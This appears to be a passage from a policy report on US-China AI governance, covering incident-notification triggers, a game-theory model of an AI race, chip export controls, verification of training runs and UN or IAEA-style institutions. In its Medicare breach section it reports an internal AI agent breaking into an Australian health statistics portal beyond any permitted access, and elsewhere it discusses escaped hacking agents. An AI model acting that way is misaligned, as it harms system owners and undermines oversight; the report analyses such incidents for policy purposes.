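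Because no single trigger suits every purpose, an agreement could use compute to decide which developers to watch, test results and autonomy to decide what precautions they need, and incidents to decide whom to notify. This would be more complicated than a single threshold, but a mistake in one measure would do less damage.

### Forecasts and what they forecast

Forecasts published in 2026 differ by as much as 70 years, partly because they are about different capabilities. The superforecasters' date of 2028 is for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. AI Impacts reports that researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task by 2042 and every occupation by 2098.

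The 2028 date is compatible with either of the later ones, because software tasks are a small part of human work. AI Impacts asked what would be technically feasible, not what employers would adopt, and told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. A war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories would break that assumption.

An official who expects AGI in 2098 can reasonably put research and technical standards ahead of a treaty, while one who expects it in 2042 has time, though limited, to build an inspectorate. The IAEA opened in 1957, less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it, but the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons did not take effect until 1970. Amodei, by contrast, warned in September that a swarm of agents might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, Illinois's compulsory audits will start too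 late, in 2028.

The agents in Amodei's scenario need only be very good at hacking and badly aligned, so they don't have to be AGI by any of the stricter definitions. A minister who asks when AGI will arrive could therefore get an accurate answer, conclude that there is plenty of time, and be unprepared for the attack. Governments that disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive could still agree now on what to do about agents that break into computers.

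How people expect the contest over superintelligence to end also matters. Trump said "you're probably not going to have a second place", IANS reported in *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Someone who believes this sees even a six-week delay as risking defeat, while someone who expects several countries to reach similar abilities a few months apart sees much less risk in waiting.

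### Shared terms and graded responses

Liu Chong works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank tied to China's security ministry. He proposes that China and the United States agree on shared terms for AI risks and on graded levels of response, instead of a fixed red line.

A government that reports crossing a red line also admits to breaking the agreement, however minor the incident. Grading incidents by severity would let it report a small accident without admitting a breach. But each country would be tempted to grade its own accidents as minor, so the grades would need definitions that outsiders could check. A few absolute limits might still be worth having where a graded response would come too late, such as a requirement for human control of nuclear launches.

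Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have held 14 dialogues on AI and security since October 2019, and each side has already published three reports on AI terms, according to Lu and colleagues. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends a standing dialogue with a narrow scope and regular meetings, drawing on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. One of its first tasks would be to agree on shared definitions.

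Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) suggests starting from the three categories in the International AI Safety Report: misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. This is sensible, but negotiators could agree on the term "systemic risks" and still mean different things by it. The report uses it for broad social effects, such as disruption of the labour market, while EU law also includes engineered epidemics and loss of control.

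American experts have suggested more specific triggers for notifying the other government, which VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, collected:

- Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.
- Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber-attack that shuts down a hospital.
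- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks. She says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

These triggers fit Liu's idea of grades quite well. Triolo's could lead to a message between technical staff, Chan's to a call between senior officials, and Sisson's nuclear case to a call between presidents. Triolo adds that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. A break-in at an Australian government website shows how important those rules are.

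### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked some of the safeguards on the company's public models was researching medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes how it failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

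OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of past runs and had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company waited another 29 days to tell the government. On 10 September it emailed an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. Even within one government, views differed on how serious the breach was. The agency rated the incident "low" in impact and took nine days from the email to inform the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then called the situation "obviously unacceptable", as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

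Under Triolo's trigger, this breach would call for notification. Under Chan's it probably would not, because nobody lost medical care or much money.

The table compares what would have happened if a public health agency in each of the six jurisdictions had run the portal. It applies the main rules in force in September 2026, before New York's 72-hour deadline takes effect.

| Owner of the portal | Developer's duty | Victim's duty |
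|---|---|---|
| United States | California requires a report within 15 days of a "critical safety incident", but probably not for a breach in which nobody was hurt; no general federal AI duty | A federal agency must tell the cybersecurity agency CISA within an hour of identifying a breach |
| China | No AI-specific duty that clearly covers an unreleased model | Network operators must report larger incidents within hours; this one may be too small |
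| European Union | Report a "serious incident" to the AI Office without undue delay; doubtful here because of the limited harm and the internal model | Public bodies covered by the NIS2 cybersecurity directive must give a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours |
| United Kingdom | No AI-specific duty | Tell the data protection regulator within 72 hours if a breach puts people's personal data at risk; otherwise mainly government policy |
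| Canada | No AI-specific duty | Government policy tells federal departments to report cyber incidents to the national cyber centre |
| Russia | No reporting duty identified in the 2026 AI law | Operators of critical infrastructure must tell the security service's incident centre, generally within 24 hours, or three for the most important systems |

In most of the six jurisdictions, then, the law would probably not have made OpenAI report the breach any sooner. But if the breach had counted as a critical safety incident in California, or a serious incident under the EU's Code of Practice, OpenAI would have had at most 15 days to report it. Counted from 12 August, that deadline would have been 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI emailed Australia.

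The victims' deadlines are much shorter, but they start only when the victim knows about the breach. Australia's systems did not detect it, so even a one-hour deadline would have had no effect until OpenAI's email arrived. Similarly, none of the developers' deadlines would have covered the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach. Only better monitoring of its agents could have shortened that period.

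California's reports go to a state office and the EU's go to the AI Office, but neither reporting duty requires the developer to warn the organisation whose server its agent entered. If the portal had been British, the only AI-specific report might have gone to the California office, and only if the state's definition covered the breach.

An American company might also hesitate to send details of a security flaw to a portal run by a rival state such as China or Russia. It could ask the US government to pass on the warning, but no general federal law requires the company to tell the government about the flaw. An incident channel between governments could therefore go unused because American officials did not know there was anything to report.

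## Whether the United States and China can restrain a race

A channel for reporting incidents leaves each country free to develop AI as fast as it can. Restraining a race would require much more, because each government would have to slow its own companies and rely on its rival to do the same. Whether that is sensible depends on how valuable a lead is and how dangerous a race would be.

### What a lead is worth

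Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has led his country's recent AI talks with China and wants American laboratories to stay ahead. In November he called their lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyber-attacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A defender with the better model may find and fix flaws before an attacker with a weaker one can exploit them.

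Amodei argues that a lead could also allow more time for testing, since a country that is a year ahead could spend six months testing a model and still release it first. That country would have more to bargain with too, because it could offer to slow down or to sell better chips. Some people in Washington go further and believe the first country to build AGI will win everything. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times in May that this belief left almost no support among policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI.

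The arguments about time and bargaining work only if whoever holds the lead is willing to give up part of it. In September Trump claimed to be ahead "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half". He also said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he wasn't looking to "open it up" to China, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. Under that approach, the United States would not use its lead to do extra testing or to secure a deal.

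In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao Qian (2026) of Tsinghua University makes the opposite case, arguing that an AI-enabled cyber-attack or a biological accident could harm both countries wherever it began. She also worries that governments will mistake malfunctions for attacks. If an escaped American AI agent entered a Chinese power company's network, officials in Beijing might have only hours to decide whether the U.S. government had sent it. They would be more likely to assume it had if they already saw every American advance as a threat.

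Xiao asks Washington to change its mindset but asks nothing comparable of Beijing. Her proposals (expert dialogues, channels for communicating about incidents, and joint discussion of testing) also wouldn't slow anyone's AI development. But her point about mistaken attacks holds even if runaway AI is science fiction.

### A race as a two-player game

A simple game with invented payoffs can show when restraint makes sense. Each country either restrains its developers or races. If both restrain their developers, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Any race, by one country or both, also carries a probability *p* of a catastrophe that reduces each country's payoff by *L*, so a race reduces each country's expected payoff by *pL*.

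| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | US 3, China 3 | US 1 − *pL*, China 4 − *pL* |
| **US races** | US 4 − *pL*, China 1 − *pL* | US 2 − *pL*, China 2 − *pL* |

Suppose Washington expects Beijing to hold back. The United States then expects a payoff of 3 from restraint and 4 − *pL* from racing, so restraint is at least as good as racing if *pL* is 1 or more. If *pL* is less than 1, the game is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

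If the United States expects China to race, it expects a payoff of 1 − *pL* from restraint and 2 − *pL* from racing. Racing is better by 1 however bad the catastrophe would be, because China's racing creates the danger either way. When *pL* is at least 1, the game therefore has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing. Both countries prefer mutual restraint, but if both are racing, neither can get there by changing course alone.

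If *L* is 10, the threshold for *p* is 10%, and one government with an estimate below that is enough to start a race. A government that puts the risk at 5% expects 3.5 from racing alone and 3 from restraint, so it races. A rival that puts the risk at 20% will also race if it knows the first government will, because it expects 0 from racing and −1 from restraint.

Shared evidence could help by persuading the sceptic that the risk is above 10%, so the two governments have a reason to compare test results and incidents even if they are not planning a treaty. But the evidence could also convince both governments that the risk is 2%, in which case racing would be the better strategy in the game.

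Agreement about the danger isn't enough either, because each side also needs some assurance about what the other will do. If *q* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint has the higher average payoff when *q* × *pL* is greater than 1. A government therefore needs less confidence in its rival the more dangerous it thinks a race is. With *L* at 10, a government that puts the risk at 20% must be more than 50% confident that its rival will hold back, and one that puts it at 12.5% must be more than 80% confident.

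The game makes some strong assumptions, most importantly that a second racer adds no danger. In reality, two countries in a close race might both skip tests that a single leader would have run. Suppose one country racing alone creates a 5% risk and two racing together create a 20% risk. A country facing a racer would then get 0.5 from restraint and 0 from racing, so it should give way, and mutual racing would no longer be stable. But each country would still get 3.5 from racing alone, so each would try to convince the other that it would never give way. A lead might bring some safety in this version, but only if the other country accepted being behind.

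The game also treats each country as one player. The American side includes at least five competing companies, and a president who wanted restraint would have to impose it on all of them. Repeated play could make cooperation easier, since a country that cheated this year might lose its partner's cooperation next year. The two countries may also have different goals. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see several races, including ones in manufacturing and robotics, rather than a single race to AGI. If winning the AGI race alone were worth only 3 to Beijing instead of 4, even a small risk would make mutual restraint its better choice.

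*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams that can each gain speed by taking fewer precautions. In the model, the danger increases when the teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to skip precautions. Governments might therefore do better to share evidence about how AI systems fail than about how far ahead their best ones are.

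### Export controls and China's lag

The United States has tried to make it harder for China to race. Since October 2022 it has required licences to sell China AI chips above a certain performance, along with many of the tools for making them. The Netherlands and Japan also restrict exports of some chipmaking machines. In November 2026 the best chip that Chinese companies could buy with a licence was Nvidia's H200, which is no longer Nvidia's most advanced. Trump told Fox News that he might allow sales of the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

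Chinese companies could also rent advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules to stop this. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a news aggregator's summary, says the new rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies headquartered in the United States.

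Supporters of the controls can point out that computing power is easier to withhold than the other ingredients of frontier AI. Ideas spread through papers and researchers change employers, but a developer can't do a training run that needs 100,000 chips without obtaining them. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, told the Los Angeles Times that leaders of China's top laboratories had openly complained about their lack of computing power, and that some had said they might never catch up. The controls also give Washington something to trade. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that looser chip controls were one of Xi's main requests at the September summit.

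Opponents reply that the controls push China to build an industry that the United States can't influence. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chip supply. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes Trump making a similar point: "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves." Washington could require Nvidia to build tracking into the chips it exports, but it has no such power over Huawei. The controls also make Chinese officials suspicious of American safety proposals, which lowers *q* in the game.

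Which side is right depends a good deal on when dangerous AI arrives. If it is two or three years away, delaying China now could make a big difference, because Chinese factories may not catch up in time. If it is twenty years away, China will probably have its own advanced chips by then, and the United States will have lost sales and trust over controls that gave it only a temporary advantage.

Estimates of China's current lag are hard to compare. Trump's figure of a year or more is only a claim. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated early in 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Converting the 19-point gap on Artificial Analysis' index in November into months would require scores for older American models on the same version of the index. The real American lead may also be larger because of unreleased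 internal models.

The gap in chips looks larger. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind", though as a defender of the controls he has a reason to say they work. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who also supports the controls, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2% as much in 2027.

Money is also a factor, according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. In May, investors valued OpenAI at nearly $800 billion, compared with about $20 billion for leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies.

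McGuire thinks any talks are harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reports. A rival too far behind to catch up might accept limits on both sides, and an equal might fear a tie, but a country seven months behind can believe that one more good year will close the gap.

### How inspectors could check an agreement

If the United States and China agreed not to train models above a certain amount of computation without telling each other, inspectors would need to find where the chips were running and work out what they had computed.

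**Tracking chips.** Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, so manufacturers could record every serial number and buyer, and owners could report each resale. To check a chip's location, a trusted computer nearby would send it a coded question and time the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the computer, since the signal has to go there and back. A quick reply to a computer in Kuala Lumpur would show that the chip wasn't in Beijing. A slow reply wouldn't show where the chip was, because networks are often slow.

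Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software of this kind, but customers could choose whether to install it, and smugglers presumably won't. The think tank CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, a range so wide that it shows how poor the existing records are. Tracking under a treaty would also have to cover chips already in China and chips made in Chinese factories, which requires Beijing's help.

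**Inspecting data centres.** A site with 100,000 advanced chips needs about 140 megawatts of power, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. Satellites can photograph the buildings, electrical substations and cooling units, and Epoch AI already estimates the size of large data centres from satellite images and public permits. Inspectors on the ground could then compare the chips' serial numbers with the manufacturers' records. They could also look at the cables, because a large training run needs very fast connections between chips.

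Existing methods can find large civilian AI data centres, at least when nobody tries hard to hide them, but a state might spread its chips over many small sites or put them on a military base. Rivals have not tested inspections inside data centres, and no treaty lets American and Chinese officials examine each other's. Companies would also worry that an inspector could steal a model.

**Checking training runs.** Counting chips doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, proposes a way to tell. During training, each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model's current weights, and the developer would keep the training data and a log of the steps. Inspectors would later rerun randomly chosen stretches of training and check that the results matched the fingerprints.

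Inspectors could check a training run by repeating a random sample of its segments. If the developer had falsified 5% of the segments, a sample of 60 would catch at least one about 95% of the time. The developer would also have to account for what its chips did the rest of the time. Otherwise, it could keep an accurate log of one run and hide another.

Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud tested a related method in 2023 on language models about the size of GPT-2, which are tiny by today's standards. Nobody has publicly shown that such checks work on a frontier model whose owner is trying to cheat. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors must tolerate small mismatches, and a dishonest owner might hide changes among them. Rerunning parts of a secret model without exposing it would also require a computer that both governments trust.

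Inspections could be useful even if they miss some secret races. Suppose the government that puts the risk at 5% races in secret, and inspectors have some chance of catching it early. If they do, its rival races too, and the government gets the payoff for mutual racing instead of the payoff for racing alone. With a 25% chance of detection, racing in secret has an average payoff of 3, the same as restraint. If the chance is any higher, even this sceptical government does better by keeping the agreement. Good verification could therefore make up for some disagreement about the danger, though real inspectors might find it very hard to know how often they would catch a secret race.

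Amodei told the UN Security Council in September that countries should start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify each other's commitments. The ban would be easy to sign, but it is an odd place to start building verification, because a weapons project might need only a small laboratory and a model that is already available, whereas a frontier training run needs a site visible from space.

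### The talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

The published results of the AI talks between the American and Chinese governments do not limit which systems either country may train. The table separates what both governments confirmed from what only one announced or what they left open.

| Meeting | Confirmed by both governments | Announced by one side, or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | The talks took place | No agreed measures |
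| Lima, November 2024 | People should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | How anyone would check this |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The leaders discussed AI | China announced an official dialogue; the United States did not immediately do so |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and plans for an incident channel | When the channel opens and what would trigger it |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No specific AI commitment in writing | American officials announced human control of military AI and "joint guardrails" |

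Biden and Xi approved the first US-China talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Four people who attended the talks in Geneva the following May told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, believed that Beijing saw any American proposal for limits as "a trap". The newspaper names only American former officials, so Chinese delegates might describe the meeting differently. Chinese officials could hardly dismiss runaway AI as academic today, because China's own safety framework now covers loss of control.

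The Lima statement on nuclear weapons was the first concrete agreement, but it is narrow. A government could still let AI analyse radar warnings and recommend a launch, as long as a person made the final decision. A frightened president with five minutes to decide might simply accept the recommendation.

Sullivan urged Trump's team to continue the talks but found little interest. That changed in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel to communicate about AI. After the visit, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two governments had agreed to hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). But CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that Washington had not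 issued a similar statement.

Officials discussed AI again in New York on 20 September, during trade talks between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in one sentence. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue between the countries, a description that excludes the earlier talks in Geneva. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

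Four days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington. On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is". The White House then announced that the two countries had established a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They had only agreed to establish the incident channel. Yeni Şafak reports that Bessent suggested the dialogue could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside governments.

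In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This would be useful even without much trust, because each country could run the other's tests on its own models without revealing the results. He also warned against illusions about the countries' differences. The new chip rule came six days later, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

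Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI risks and for keeping AI under human control. That account didn't mention chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, which also relied on the Chinese account, reported that both sides promised an action plan for stable relations and more cooperation on AI.

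Bessent went further the next day, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks includes this. Bessent first described the agreement as covering "any military decisions" and then spoke of "major" military actions. The first could cover a drone's choice of target, while the second might cover only the order to begin a campaign. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

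Both armies have reasons to interpret it loosely. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before an enemy does. He fears that without clear limits, commanders under pressure will come to rely on AI's recommendations.

Trump announced the "joint guardrails" at a White House briefing on 20 November. He said superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would act together. KJZZ reports that nobody had explained what the guardrails would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. But the announcement was a change of tone for a president who had refused to put brakes on AI in September. Beijing could reasonably wait for a written text before treating the announcement as a change of policy.

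The White House had promised another exchange in the AI dialogue by November. The Korea Times expected it to take place at the Shenzhen summit, and neither government appears to have announced a separate session. Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for their first three-way meeting, where they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). Sources cited in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) saw the summit chiefly as a setting for that meeting. In September, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House planned to ask the other members not to create new AI oversight bodies.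 That would leave room for guardrails between Washington and Beijing, but neither has published a draft. The two presidents will also have to divide their attention between AI and trade, because the tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027.

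## Who should make international rules

Any guardrails that Trump and Xi agree on will bind only the United States and China, but an escaped AI agent could do damage in other countries too. Governments and experts have made four main proposals for who should write rules that cover more countries.

| Rule-maker | Main supporters | Who decides | Who inspects | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
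| United Nations | China, Russia (for civilian AI), many developing countries | The General Assembly, without binding force, or the Security Council, with it | Nobody now; the Council could appoint inspectors | Criticism, or sanctions if no permanent member objects |
| New specialised agency | Bengio, Marcus, Russell, Yang | A board of member states | The agency's own staff | The board reports the state to the Security Council or cuts off its supplies |
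| Club of willing states | Britain, Canada, the EU, Amodei | The members, usually by consensus | The members' own institutes | The members shut the offender out of markets or joint work |
| National governments, with limited coordination | The Trump administration | Each government | National regulators or auditors | Penalties at home |

Some people and governments support more than one approach. Bengio wants an agency but also co-chairs a UN panel. Britain works mostly through clubs of countries, but it told the Security Council in September that it wants "a single set of global principles and standards", according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

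### The United Nations

The UN's main advantage is that almost every country already belongs to it. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had little part in shaping. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* reports that 128 delegations raised AI in this year's General Assembly debate, up from five in the debate four years earlier.

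UN General Assembly resolutions on AI are only recommendations. The Security Council can bind every member state, but it needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States, China, Russia and Britain each have a veto, as does France, an EU member. Of the six jurisdictions, only Canada has none. The Council is therefore very unlikely to order an American or Chinese company to stop a training run.

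The UN Security Council could more easily act against people whom no permanent member wants to protect. In 2004 its Resolution 1540 required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. A similar resolution could cover the use of AI to make such weapons, which is the use Amodei wants countries to ban first. But the Council left national governments to enforce the 2004 resolution and learns about their progress largely from their own reports.

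France chaired the Council's briefing on AI on 23 September 2026. The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings* quotes a European diplomat who said the central question was whether algorithms interacting with each other could one day start a war. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that Sam Altman told the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, and that Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent".

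The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, then gave opposite answers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." According to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, he wanted the UN to share best practices that help countries build their own expertise. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for quickly creating a global system based on consensus. CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026) says he also accused unnamed major powers of using monopolies to keep their technological lead.

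Kratsios has a point, because the UN has nobody who tests models as AISI does. But most national governments understand frontier models no better than the UN does, so his argument is an equally good reason to doubt the national rules he prefers.

RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ* (2026) reports that Russia's UN mission objected to the UN Security Council itself, saying it had enough Western members to impose a self-interested approach on everyone else. The complaint is odd because Russia can veto the Council's resolutions, although a veto doesn't stop other members from holding meetings and choosing the speakers.

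### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies by consensus, according to the UN's *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who write an annual report on existing research. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, is a forum where every government can discuss policy. Neither body can test models or give orders.

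Even so, the United States opposed the panel and the Dialogue. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, joined only by Paraguay. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the American delegate calling them "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". China voted in favour and wanted the panel to make helping developing countries a core issue. Ukraine abstained because Russia had nominated an expert who, Ukraine said, had a management role at a state-owned bank.

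The American position changed with the president. In March 2024, under Biden, the United States led the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). China led another that July, which passed unanimously.

In November 2026 the broad agreement among the other five broke down too. Russia proposed a resolution supporting the panel and the Dialogue, and the Assembly's economic committee approved it by only 79 votes to 57. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН: Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ* (2026) lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors and reports 42 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites a UN press release, reports 47 abstentions and objections from the United States and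 the EU.

Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reports a Russian diplomat's explanation that Western states wanted to delay decisions on sharing technology and helping poorer countries. But EU countries had backed the panel in February, so they presumably objected to something in this text, or to Russia's leading role, rather than to the panel. The full Assembly is due to vote in December.

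Russia's resolution leaves out military uses of AI, and Russia is much less keen on a UN role there. In 2024 it and North Korea cast the only votes against a committee resolution on military AI, which 165 countries supported, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. On 21 November 2026 the separate Geneva talks on autonomous weapons ended with a promise to work towards an accord by 2028. Nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, but the talks require consensus, and The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. The United States and Russia both resist binding rules for their weapons, although they disagree about the UN's role in civilian AI.

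### How the IAEA works

Those who want a specialised agency usually have the IAEA in mind. In May 2025 an expert panel chaired by the Millennium Project's Jerome Glenn reported on AGI to the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly. The Council is an association of former Assembly presidents, so it can make recommendations but can't commit any government to them. The panel included Bengio, Stuart Russell, Jaan Tallinn and China's Xue Lan, but nobody from Russia. It proposed a special session of the Assembly on AGI, an observatory to track progress towards AGI, a certification system and a framework convention. It asked only for a feasibility study of an agency.

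In 2023, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues also suggested "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, with powers to inspect systems and require audits. Before the September briefing, an OpenAI executive said Altman would ask governments for benchmarks to measure AI's capabilities and companies' safeguards. Such benchmarks would be useful but would not give an inspector the right to enter a data centre.

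IAEA inspectors spend much of their time on accounting. A country without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare its nuclear material and describe the plants that hold it. Each plant keeps a ledger, and inspectors compare it with what they measure:

Missing material = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 15. It should have 105. If inspectors find 97, then 8 kilograms are missing, which is the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Small measurement errors are normal, so inspectors also need to know how large a discrepancy such errors could produce. They use cameras and tamper-evident seals to monitor the material between visits. The IAEA aims to detect a loss of separated plutonium within about a month, because a country could turn it into a weapon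 in weeks.

The ledger covers only the material a country declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme while they were checking its declared material. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that more than 140 countries have brought into force. It lets inspectors visit more places, often with a day's notice, and swab surfaces for traces of enriched uranium.

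If the IAEA's 35-member board finds a country in breach, it reports the case to the Security Council. This can fail, as it did with North Korea, where inspectors found a problem but had no power to stop it. In 1992 the inspectors' samples didn't match North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had made. North Korea refused to let them into two more sites, and the board reported the country to the Council in 1993. A deal with the United States froze the nuclear programme for some years, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

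### Where the comparison breaks down

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to fissile material, because they are scarce and inspectors can count them. The accounting used for nuclear material would also work for chips. If a data centre starts with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000 and ships 15,000, inspectors should find 105,000.

But chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium, because they are the equipment for making the dangerous product, which is the trained model. A ledger can show that 8 kilograms of plutonium are missing, but it can't show that someone has copied a model's weights, because the original is still there. Monthly inspections might be frequent enough to catch a training run that lasts for months, but they would be far too slow for a theft that takes hours.

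The amount of computing power that matters also keeps falling. Physics limits how far better design can reduce the plutonium a bomb needs, but researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,600 in four years. An AI agency would have to keep lowering its limit and inspecting more sites, and its members would have to agree on each change.

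Private ownership need not prevent international inspection. Private companies run nuclear reactors in Japan, and the IAEA inspects them because the Japanese government has accepted responsibility for them. Finding qualified inspectors is a harder problem. Governments built the first nuclear weapons and trained the people who understood them, but an AI agency would have to recruit many of its inspectors from the companies they would inspect, probably at much lower salaries.

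The biggest political difference between the IAEA and an AI agency is which countries each would need to inspect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France as nuclear-weapon states, and mainly aims to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Those five let the IAEA inspect only the civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI agency would need to begin with the United States and China, which have never accepted full nuclear inspections. If it exempted them, it would protect whoever was already ahead.

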